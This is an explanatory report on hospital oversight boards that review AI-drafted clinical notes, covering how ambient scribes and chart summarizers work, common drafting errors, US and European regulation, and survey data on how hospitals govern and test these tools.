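# Hospital oversight boards for AI-drafted clinical notes

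## How AI drafts notes inside the health record, and what an oversight board is

Hospitals keep patients' charts in software called the electronic health record (EHR). Over the past few years, the companies that sell this software have added generative AI that writes parts of the chart, such as clinic visit notes, hospital stay summaries, and digests of old entries. The text does not become official until a clinician has checked and signed it. Each hospital decides which features to turn on, for which staff, and on what terms, and many have given that decision to an internal committee. This report calls these committees "oversight boards," though their local names vary.

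Epic is the leading US vendor of health record software. In 2024 it held more than 42% of the country's acute care hospital market and nearly 55% of the beds, according to figures from the research firm Klas that Healthcare Dive reported. A drafting feature that Epic adds to its software can therefore reach a large share of US hospitals within months.

### What a clinical note is for

The next clinician reads a note to continue the patient's care. That clinician may be the night-shift doctor, the family physician who sees the patient a week after discharge, or the note's author six months later. For an inpatient stay, the key passage is the hospital course, the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened between admission and discharge.

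Medical coders use the same text for billing. They assign standard codes to the diagnoses and services in the visit summary, and those codes go into the insurance claim, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A diagnosis wrongly included in a draft can therefore end up on a bill. Billing for more than the patient's condition or treatment justifies is called "upcoding". In TechTarget's *Navigating the regulatory pitfalls of AI charting*, Julie McGuire of the advisory firm BDO warned that AI charting could lead to upcoding.

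The signed note is also a legal record, which lawyers use as evidence of what the clinician found and did. Patients read their notes too, usually through an online portal such as Epic's MyChart.

The harm an error causes depends on who reads the note. If a note says a patient "denies chest pain" when the patient reported it, the error can mislead a cardiologist without affecting the bill. Recording a counselling session that never took place may do little harm to treatment but still amount to a false claim.

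### From conversation to note

An ambient scribe records the conversation during a visit and drafts the note from it, whereas older dictation software needed the doctor to speak the finished sentences. Scribes are appealing because they could reduce administrative work, which takes up 7 hours of the average American clinician's 57-hour week, according to GAO.

The clinician first asks for consent to record. In the pilot behind *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, once everyone present had agreed, clinicians pressed a button in Haiku, Epic's phone app, to start DAX Copilot, a scribe from Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes the next steps. The microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers.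 Speech-recognition software then looks for the wording that best fits both the sound and the patterns of language in its training data. Where people mumble or talk over each other, several wordings may fit, and the software outputs one. Further processing separates the speech by voice, a step called diarization, and gives each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative.

A language model receives the finished transcript and instructions for formatting the note. It writes the note piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far, until it has filled the sections clinicians expect: history of the complaint, physical examination, assessment and plan. In the DAX Copilot pilot, the draft usually came back in less than a minute. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Signing makes it part of the legal record, and the signer is responsible for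 every sentence in it.

Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it, and Kuhn attributes the typical errors to this. The note leaves out anything nobody says aloud, such as a limp the doctor noticed, the patient's hand on the sore spot, or the reason for not ordering a scan. If the software mislabels who is speaking, a doctor's question can become a patient's complaint, or a mother's illness her son's. The language model may fill in an incomplete story to match the familiar pattern of a disease. Transcription can also work less well for some patients. Kuhn cites work on home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients, although that work did not test a complete AI scribe.

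His narrative review explains how errors arise but does not pool figures on how often they occur. The explanation is still useful because a reviewer cannot tell from a fluent draft at which stage it went wrong. GAO points out that some tools keep neither the recording nor the transcript, so nobody can compare the note with the visit.

### From chart to summary

Chart-based drafting needs no microphone. The software selects entries already in the chart, and a language model summarizes them. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such tool works, the hospital-course feature that Epic offered its customers for testing in December 2023. Most of the team worked at NYU Langone Health in New York, and at least one member listed Epic as an employer.

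The tool used an older model, GPT-3.5, to summarise each eligible note of more than 500 characters. GPT-4 merged these summaries into one for each day, then wrote "deltas", short accounts of what had changed from one day to the next. The final prompt combined the summarised admission note, the first day's summary, all the deltas and some further patient data. The designers summarised in stages because the models of the time could not process a whole stay at once, but summarising summaries frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models accept longer inputs, so these stages are no longer needed, and Epic's drafts now cite the source notes for each fact.

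This process avoids mishearing errors, but the draft can repeat anything in the chart, including old passages that a busy doctor has copied forward without editing. The draft also depends on the rule for selecting chart entries. Under a 500-character minimum, a one-line entry such as "family declines surgery" would never reach the model.

The hospital builds part of the tool. At NYU Langone, a team of seven, six of them physicians, spent six weeks writing and testing the prompt and choosing the default settings. Another hospital that uses the same Epic feature with a different prompt effectively has a different tool.

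Epic's Art, its set of AI features for clinicians, also includes Insights, which summarizes the chart before a visit. Epic put its use at over 16 million times a month in February 2026. Clinicians read these summaries but do not need to sign them, so sign-off does not serve as a safeguard in the same way it does for drafted notes.

A related feature drafts replies and other messages to patients. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Art writes a plain-language message about a laboratory or imaging result while the clinician is viewing the result, and the clinician edits the message before it goes out. A patient is less likely than a colleague to spot a clinical mistake in the message.

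### AI Charting and its rivals

Epic announced its own ambient scribe, AI Charting, at its annual Users Group Meeting on 19 August 2025. According to a spokesperson in Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025), Epic's phone and tablet apps capture the audio, Microsoft supplies transcription, diarization and some components of the note, and Epic assembles the final text. The general release came on 4 February 2026, when at least seven organisations were already using the tool, Corey Miller, Epic's vice president of research and development, said in TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). The first was Group Health Cooperative of South Central Wisconsin, a health plan that runs its own clinics and developed the tool with Epic. Its press release, *New Epic Artificial Intelligence Tool Transforms the Health Care Experience* (2026), stated that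 the tool runs only with the patient's consent and that recordings are stored for a limited time. It also included Epic's early figures on minutes saved.

AI Charting drafts the visit note, lets the clinician change its layout by voice, and queues up orders that it infers from the conversation. The clinician must review both the text and the orders before anything goes through. The orders deserve separate attention because they set tests and prescriptions in motion. Epic extended the tool to nurses in March 2026 (Southwick, 2026, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*), and by August it was marketing it as "Chart with Art". An Epic spokesperson said in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* that the company uses "a variety of different models" through Microsoft's cloud, so the underlying models may change while the tool looks the same to a hospital.

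Other companies' ambient scribes were already common in Epic hospitals when Epic entered the market. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Epic's marketplace for outside software listed 12 ambient scribes. Of 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, 62.6% belonged to a health system that had installed one or was installing it. That figure overstates daily use, because a hospital counted as an adopter even if only other hospitals in its system had the tool. DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations. Some rival tools run inside Epic's own screens, while others require more work from the clinician. In one paediatric study of Abridge, clinicians opened the EHR and a separate web portal side by side.

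The distinction between drafting from the visit conversation and drafting from the chart is already becoming less clear. In August 2026, Epic introduced Ergo Visit, which compiles information from the patient's record for the clinician and drafts orders and after-visit summaries during the appointment. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with it (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*).

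### Features that arrive in an upgrade

When a hospital buys a scribe from a new company, someone has to approve the price, lawyers negotiate a contract that covers patient data, and security staff examine the supplier. A feature inside the EHR may skip all of that, because the vendor is already under contract, the data are already in its system, and a routine update adds the feature as a setting that an analyst can turn on. Penn State Health, for example, has contracted for Epic's full AI package and is now choosing which parts to have ready at launch, according to *Why Penn State Health is adopting Epic’s entire AI suite* in Becker's Hospital Review. Once a hospital has paid for the package, no one has to approve a price for each feature. AI Charting may be a partial exception, since hospitals considering it in February 2026 were still waiting to hear its price.

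The volume of new features makes this harder. In Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘blistering’ pace* (2026), Cherodeep Goswami, chief information officer of the Providence system, relayed Epic's statement that each quarterly update now brings more features than 18 months of updates once did. Hospitals have responded differently. Parkview Health in Indiana switched on 18 generative features at once for all its providers. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 and plans a gradual rollout with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). UW Health in Wisconsin gives its fullest review to truly new features and fast-tracks those that resemble ones it has already approved.

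UW Health's rule is a sensible way to ration limited attention, but much depends on what counts as a resemblance. A chart digest written for the doctor and a hospital-course summary written for the legal record may run on the same model but carry quite different risks. These executives described a flow of new functions for which a purchase no longer works as the trigger for review, though none described a feature that went live without anyone reviewing it.

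### Errors, trust and reliance

An invented visit illustrates the terms. A 70-year-old man sees his doctor about a cough and mentions in passing that he stopped taking his blood thinner last week because of nosebleeds.

A hallucination is a statement in the draft that neither the conversation nor the chart supports. The draft of this visit reads "lungs clear on examination", though the doctor never listened to his chest. An omission is a clinically relevant fact from the conversation or chart that is missing from the draft, such as the stopped blood thinner. Omissions are arguably harder to catch, because nothing in the draft points to them.

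Authors use these words differently. Small and colleagues write "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) graded inaccuracy separately from hallucination, so a garbled dose would count as an inaccuracy and an invented drug as a hallucination. Both are hallucinations in the broad sense above. Anyone comparing error rates from two audits has to check which definition each one used.

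Trust is what a clinician reports about the tool, as when she tells a survey that her scribe is "nearly always right". Reliance is what she does with a draft, whether she accepts it, edits it or discards it. For example, she might change one word and sign. A doctor who says she doubts the tool may still sign its drafts unread at the end of a long clinic. The 84% acceptance rate in Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade* therefore measures reliance, and does not show whether the drafts were good enough to accept.

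Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the tool is at a given task. For example, a doctor who has learned that her AI scribe records symptoms well but makes mistakes with medicines would skim the history and check every drug against the medication list. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. For example, the draft lists the patient's blood thinner as a current medicine. The doctor heard him say he had stopped taking it, but she misses the error because the drafts have been fine all week.

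### What an oversight board is

An oversight board is the hospital's internal committee that reviews AI tools and can approve, limit or stop them. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia set up its AI Center for Excellence in 2022. The American Medical Association (AMA) article *On health AI, Jefferson Health moves quickly—but with care* reports that ambient listening was one of the first big projects the group discussed, and that it also evaluated Epic's "starter kit" of chart summaries, patient-message replies and billing codes. Duke University (2026) describes a Duke Health program that builds evaluation and continuing monitoring into the health system's operations. At Ochsner, reviewers ask whether a tool's likely gains justify its risks. "It's never about 'Can we make it zero risk?'" Dr. Basow said in the AMA's *Ochsner Health provides the AI support physicians are looking for*.

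The board of trustees, which is separate from the oversight board, governs the hospital as an institution, including its finances, its strategy and the appointment of its chief executive. It may receive reports from the oversight board, but it does not examine individual software features.

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, protects people who take part in research. Turning on an AI drafting feature for ordinary care does not usually count as research, so the committee may never review it. Even NYU Langone's comparison of AI-drafted and physician-written hospital courses was exempt from ethics review under the hospital's self-certification rules, because the team ran it as an operational pre-pilot.

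Miller told Healthcare Dive that Epic had "tested and validated AI Charting extensively before general release", with much of the testing done side by side with clinicians, and that Epic and its customers track how many changes clinicians make to drafts. Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, said in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* that the company expects to spend more hours auditing and evaluating its AI than building it. There is no particular reason to doubt this effort, but Epic has a product to sell, and it cannot test in advance every combination of prompt, note template, specialty and patient population that its customers will create. Hospitals also cannot assume that a regulator has filled the gap, because AI Charting is probably not a medical device, according to McGuire.

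## What laws and official guidance leave to hospitals

A hospital is responsible for its patient records under laws much older than generative AI. The software that drafts notes is largely unregulated as a product, and a common explanation for oversight boards is that hospitals have had to regulate it themselves. In the United States, a vendor needs no approval to sell a note-drafting feature unless the feature counts as a medical device, and most of these features probably do not.

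### Duties a hospital already has

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. The contract limits what the company may do with that information, whether it is in a recorded visit or a chart entry. Some states, including California, also require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

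Hospitals that take Medicare patients must keep accurate and complete records, and the person responsible for a service must authenticate the entry that describes it, whether a person or software wrote the first draft. The False Claims Act penalises billing the government on the basis of a false record if the biller knows the record is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A hospital might violate that section if its AI scribe regularly garbled the speech of patients with one accent, whether or not the scribe is a medical device. Licensing boards and malpractice courts hold clinicians responsible for the notes they sign.

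Suppose the draft note for the invented patient omits that he stopped his blood thinner because of nosebleeds, and the doctor signs it. The next clinician will believe he is protected against clots when he is not. If he then has a stroke, a court could use these laws to judge the case, but they gave the hospital little help beforehand. None of them sets how many drafts in a thousand may omit a medication change before the tool is too unreliable to use, or specifies whether the doctor should check the draft against a transcript, the medication list or only her memory. Hospitals give several reasons of their own for forming boards, but these are the decisions the rules leave to them.

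### Is a drafting tool a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), which remains the agency's policy, reproduces the Act's wording.

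One exclusion covers software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's examples include billing, appointment schedules, admissions and inventory. The list omits clinical notes, but it is not exhaustive, and the FDA has at times treated software that helps with clinical documentation as administrative.

Another exclusion covers electronic patient record software that moves, stores, reformats or displays "the equivalent of a paper medical chart", if it meets three conditions. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of software certified under a federal programme. The function must not be meant to "interpret or analyze" patient records to diagnose or treat disease. FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?* turns these conditions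 into yes-or-no questions for developers. If the answer to the question about interpretation is yes, the exclusion does not apply and the product "may be a device".

Transcription software fits the record exclusion fairly easily, since it converts speech into text and stores it. Summarising software is harder to classify because it also selects what to include. If the man with the cough mentions his blood thinner in passing, a transcript will include the remark, but a summary will include it only if the model treats it as relevant to the visit. That selection looks like a clinical judgement, and a sceptic can add that the next doctor will treat the patient on the basis of the summary. A vendor can reply that the software is for documentation and that the doctor does the diagnosing. The vendor has the stronger argument as long as it markets the software only for paperwork, because the statute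 classifies software by its intended use.

The argument that note drafting falls outside device law weakens as the tool does more. Recording a diagnosis the doctor spoke aloud is still close to transcription, but supplying one she never voiced requires analysis of the case. The orders that AI Charting infers from a conversation raise the same difficulty. The FDA applies the device definition to each function separately, so one product could combine a note-drafting function outside device law with an order-suggesting function inside it. Congress also allows the FDA to regulate an excluded administrative or record-keeping function if the agency finds, after a set procedure, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

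The Cures Act has a further exclusion for clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians recommendations about care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency currently interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

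The last condition is harder to meet for hospital-course summaries than for visit notes. A doctor reviewing a visit note was present for the conversation it is based on, but a doctor reviewing a hospital-course summary may never have read most of the entries behind it. She can check the summary only if the tool shows her where each statement came from and she has time to look.

The guidance contains one example close to note drafting. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reports that the FDA may choose not to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed report summary and a diagnostic recommendation. The software must not analyse the image itself, and a clinician must stay involved. The firm's lawyers welcomed the example but concluded that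 the FDA's view of documentation tools in general remains unclear. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a boost to AI, although the text does not mention AI, and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA asked the public how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, in a discussion paper with 26 questions titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no policy change and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes.

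The paper's central idea is a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, from offering information, to pushing the user towards a particular step, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, although both only offer information. Innolitics helps developers through FDA review and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but its account of the paper is detailed.

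On such a grid, a visit note would probably rank low for activity, and its position on the other axis would depend on its content. A wrong allergy entry could kill someone, while a wrong date for a sprained ankle would hardly matter. An order queued for a signature would rank higher for activity, since the software has started something that the clinician must stop.

The FDA's approach to testing borrows from the training of doctors. Examiners cannot test a trainee on every case she will meet, so they test her knowledge, watch her work in increasingly realistic settings, and keep assessing her in practice. For software, the FDA describes benchmarks covering ten elements, including the handling of doses and units, consistency across repeated runs, and performance with different dialects and accents. Developers would then confirm the results by one or more of five methods, which range from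 running the tool on past cases to a prospective study. In one of these, "shadow deployment", the tool runs on real cases but nobody uses its output for care.

Several details would suit a hospital evaluating a drafting tool that the FDA never reviews. The agency wants developers to test the finished product as people will use it, rather than the language model alone. For Epic's hospital-course summary, for example, that would mean testing with the hospital's own prompt and settings. The FDA would accept an AI judge as a grader if it met the same standard of independence as a human expert. It also asks how a manufacturer should respond when the language model's supplier changes the model. This is a familiar worry for hospitals whose vendor runs several models through another company's cloud.

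The FDA has not decided how much evidence is enough. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not match regions of the grid to levels of testing. In the discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative tools now in health care may fall outside its device oversight, but it does not say which. Innolitics adds that the agency thinks documentation agents may not be devices.

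The consultation was due to close on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, counted more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Formal policy may be years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. One of the more consequential ideas in the new paper is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that this monitoring may need new legal powers.

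### Transparency rules for certified records

Another part of the US health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, now called ASTP/ONC), regulates EHR software itself through a voluntary certification programme. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to health department figures in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, so certification conditions reach almost as many hospitals as a law would.

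The HTI-1 final rule (ONC, 2024) requires developers who supply predictive decision support, including AI, as part of certified software to give users a set of facts about it. People in the field call this a "model card". Healthcare Dive reported that it includes how the tool should be used, its known risks and unsuitable uses, and how the developer maintains and updates it. The requirement took effect at the end of 2024.

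An oversight board could use such a card to learn what the vendor considers an inappropriate use, without relying on a salesperson. But the rule has limits for drafted notes. It applies to decision support, and a feature that writes up a conversation fits that label awkwardly. It also applies to what the developer supplies with certified software, so a scribe that a hospital buys separately from another company may fall outside it. The rule requires only disclosure, so a developer can comply by honestly describing a poor tool.

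ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule known as HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One of the revisions would delete the model card requirements entirely. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, officials said that nobody had demonstrated that the cards were clinically useful and that removing them suited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason deserves some weight, since the cards can't protect patients if clinicians don't read them. But a committee comparing vendors may need the information even if doctors do not.

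The proposal appeared on 29 December 2025, and ASTP/ONC took comments until 27 February 2026. In late August 2026 the agency's website still listed HTI-5 as a proposed rule, so the model card requirement apparently remained in force. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised developers not to remove existing features in anticipation of the rule. A hospital that finds the cards helpful could require the same disclosures in its contracts in case the federal requirement ends.

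### Accreditors and states

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. It covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. A hospital that followed it would have something very like an oversight board. But the guidance is voluntary, as is the certification the two organisations announced as a later step, and it sets no error rate above which a hospital should switch a tool off.

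State laws deal mostly with what patients are told, and those in California and Texas rely on clinician review as the safeguard. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires messages about a patient's clinical information to carry a notice if generative AI wrote them, along with instructions for reaching a person. This does not apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message, but the law does not define how closely the clinician must read it. Texas's Senate Bill 1188 of 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and to review the records that the AI creates.

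### England, Scotland and the European Union

Health authorities elsewhere have written guidance specifically for AI scribes. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) compares official documents from several countries and shows how much the more detailed regulatory systems cover.

NHS England's guidance of April 2025 places more work on the hospital than anything in US federal law. The hospital must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and assess the effect on data protection. One safety standard, DCB0129, requires the supplier to produce safety evidence for the product. Another, DCB0160, requires the organisation that deploys it to compile its own documentation, including a hazard log and a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use). NHS England also asks adopters to plan for monitoring, confirm that the product works for patients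 with different accents, and watch for automation bias.

It also takes a clearer position on medical devices, saying that software that uses generative AI to summarise probably is one and that software that only produces an easily checked transcript probably is not. NHS Scotland's interim position of July 2025 is firmer, treating scribes that summarise as at least Class I devices, the lowest risk class, and often as Class II. Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warned in a board paper that a hospital that signs a contract before the classification is settled may find its tool "unusable until certified".

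A US oversight board does informally much of what DCB0160 requires, but an English hospital must also record its reasoning in a standard form and make a named person responsible for it. Even so, the South West Healthcare Centre of Digital Excellence, which tested several scribe products in England, found errors in the summaries from every product. It also found that a supplier's accuracy changed as the underlying algorithms were updated, so a safety case may no longer describe the tool accurately a few months after it is written.

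In the European Union, the rules again depend on whether the tool is a medical device. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* that the AI Act does not treat a documentation tool as high-risk merely because it generates clinical text. The tool becomes high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against EU law. Most Class I devices need no such assessment, so a summariser's class could determine whether the Act's stricter duties apply to it.

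The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, include Article 14 on human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must understand what it can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. Article 14 sets no standard for the draft, but it comes closer than any US rule to addressing how carefully someone must check one, because it concerns what the reviewer is equipped to do and not only whether she signed.

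### The drafting fiction

Atiku searched government and regulators' websites until May 2026 to find out what official documents require of people who use AI scribes. He collected 74 documents in English, of which only 13 directly address scribes or AI-written notes. The other 61 cover matters such as medical devices, privacy or public-sector AI, and he used them only where they would plausibly apply to a scribe. The 13 come from British, Canadian and Australian bodies, and none from the US. This suggests that American hospitals can get little ready-made guidance from their own authorities, although a web search of this kind cannot prove that no US document exists.

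The strongest point of agreement among the 13 documents is that a draft is provisional until a clinician has reviewed it. Atiku calls this the "drafting fiction", using "fiction" in the legal sense of a convention that everyone accepts because it lets an institution work. This convention lets a hospital use one signature to reassure patients, keep its records in order and know who is responsible.

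Guidance on AI scribes differs on how to keep notes under human oversight. The scribe adds nothing directly to the record, according to North East London's leaflet for patients. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires the software to flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone reviews it. Manitoba calls for a label on the note naming the scribe that generated it. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health makes the clinician responsible for confirming that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

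The documents mostly do not explain how a clinician should confirm that a draft is accurate. Few indicate how long a careful review takes or how a clinic should protect time for it. They do not specify whether the clinician should check the draft against the audio, the transcript, the medication list or her own memory. Atiku found similar gaps in matters related to the review. Guidance rarely defines when an omission becomes a reportable incident, and none of the documents he cites on fairness sets a level of unequal performance at which a hospital should pause the tool. Several give patients the right to refuse the tool, but few specify who will type the notes when they do.

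This vagueness can reasonably be defended. Professional duties are usually general, and no rule sets how many minutes a doctor must spend reading an X-ray report. Doctors have corrected dictated letters for decades without a federal standard for proofreading. Atiku accepts that drafts are not new, but replies that older drafts tended to contain visible errors, such as a misheard word or a gap in the sentence, whereas generative text can be wrong and still read well. If he is right, a general duty to check no longer tells clinicians what to look for. Document analysis cannot show how often clinicians miss such errors, so that question needs experiments.

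His method has other limits. He coded every document alone, though he later reviewed his 714 initial codings and discarded 344 that the text did not clearly support. He also excluded material from professional bodies with no regulatory power, such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. These bodies may well offer practical advice about checking, so his finding applies only to official guidance.

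The paper on oversight asymmetry, also led by Atiku, develops the point into something a hospital can apply. Oversight is "asymmetric" when the person assigned to check an AI's output lacks the information, time or authority to do it properly. The evidence is thin. It comes from 64 public discussions on Reddit, and the account of AI documentation rests mainly on four of them. Still, it is useful to ask whether a planned feature would create this asymmetry. A hospitalist who takes over a patient on the day of discharge and must sign a summary of two weeks she did not witness is in a much weaker position to check the draft than a family doctor signing a note on a visit that ended a minute ago, even if the two drafts are equally accurate.

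### Checking a note when the recording is gone

Any standard for AI-drafted notes would need evidence of their accuracy, which is hard to get. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) reports few independent studies of accuracy, and a hospital may struggle to run its own if the tool keeps no recording or transcript. GAO's staff concluded that policymakers need more information about performance before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate. The briefing is a short technical overview, not an audit, and does not measure the problem.

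Privacy rules make it harder to check AI-drafted notes for omissions. NHS Scotland wants data from clinical sessions deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it. Ontario's privacy commissioner warns that a voice recording may be "virtually impossible to de-identify", because software can recognise a speaker and infer personal characteristics. These are good reasons to delete recordings, but once the audio and transcript are gone, a reviewer has only the note and the clinician's memory, and neither will reliably reveal an omission that the clinician overlooked.

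Manitoba's guidance tells adopters to keep recordings for 30 days, which gives a hospital a month to compare a sample of signed notes with what people said in the room. If a board accepts immediate deletion, the hospital can't make that comparison for any visit. Keeping recordings longer increases the potential harm if someone steals them.

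## Why hospitals formed boards and how they run them, from surveys and case reports

Someone inside the hospital has to decide how long to keep recordings, among many other things. Surveys suggest that most US health systems now have a committee for such decisions, but the share varies with who answered and what they counted as a committee.

### How many hospitals have a board

The highest figure, 84%, comes from *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025), a press release from Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals. It reports the results of a survey by the CHIME Foundation, a body of technology and consulting firms attached to the professional association for hospital information executives. About 43 of the 51 health care organisations surveyed had an AI governance committee. Even if those 51 were a random sample, the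 true share could be anywhere from about 72% to 92%, and the release does not explain how the organisers chose them. Organisations with AI governance are probably more likely than others to answer a survey about it.

The release also omits the wording of the questions, and readers must fill in a form at Censinet's *Download the CHIME AI Adoption Survey* to get the full results. Without a definition of a committee, a "yes" could come from a hospital whose committee can switch a feature off or from one whose committee meets twice a year to hear presentations. The difference seems to matter, since only 59% of the organisations in the release, about 30, had a formal, documented process requiring approval before anyone implements an AI tool. Even if all 30 have a committee, roughly 13 of the 43 committees are in organisations without such a process.

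In the survey, five organisations (10%) used automated monitoring to detect AI capabilities in the products they run. About half relied on informal discovery, and the same share relied on vendors' release notes. The 10% figure is not the share of hospitals that keep an inventory of their AI tools, since a hospital can also keep one by hand.

Other surveys found lower figures. HFMA, the association for health care finance managers, surveyed 233 health systems in 2025, and nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance structure, according to *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* in Becker's Hospital Review. But HFMA classed only 18% of the systems as having a mature programme, meaning a later-stage governance structure and an evolving or complete AI strategy. Another 38% had a strategy but no established governance structure. In a separate survey, covered in Becker's *Only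 2% of IT leaders say their EHR’s AI is fully developed*, just over half of health systems reported a formal committee.

Hospitals seem to have been slower to adopt binding rules than to form committees. UPMC Enterprises' *How Health Systems are Navigating the Complexities of AI* describes an earlier survey of nearly three dozen executives, which found that many systems had formed committees but only 16% had a system-wide policy. In a hospital survey that Advisory Board (2025) summarised, 29% of respondents had adopted and enforced policies on which models they run, where the models came from and who approves them. Another 48% were still drafting their AI policies.

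### What hospitals report about testing

The American Hospital Association runs a much larger annual survey on information technology. It sends the questionnaire to hospital chief executives and asks that the person who knows most about the subject, usually the chief information officer, complete it. About half of eligible non-federal acute care hospitals (2,253) replied in 2024, and researchers weight their answers to account for those that did not.

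Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used these replies to study software that calculates risks, such as a patient's chance of readmission. Among hospitals with such software, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it. Some of these hospitals may share a committee, since one committee may serve a whole health system. Nearly three-quarters named more than one accountable party, such as department leaders or a senior executive, and a quarter named four. Several parties may catch more problems than one, but each may also assume that another has done the evaluation.

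In the same survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy (71% had done so for most or all models), 74% had evaluated them for bias (57% for most or all), and 79% had monitored or evaluated them after launch (58% for most or all). Another 15% said they did not know whether anyone had evaluated accuracy, which is striking because the questionnaire goes to the hospital's best-informed person. The survey does not distinguish a test on 50 patients from one on 50,000, or show whether a poor result ever led a hospital to drop a model.

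Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, compared these testing habits with the uptake of generative AI. Of the 2,174 hospitals they analysed, 31.5% used a large language model integrated into the EHR in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 47% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and about a third did not carry out any of the checks on most of their models.

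Among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to adopt it within a year, those that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than those that did only one. Hospitals that did none were also slower to adopt than those that did one. The researchers suggest that hospitals that test carefully may wait for stronger evidence, while those that do no testing may lack the means to adopt quickly. The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot confirm either explanation.

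The hospital's EHR vendor was a stronger predictor of adoption. In 2024, 49% of Epic hospitals used generative AI in the record, compared with 16% of Oracle hospitals. Everson and colleagues concluded that vendors and money may drive adoption more than a hospital's ability to check what it adopts.

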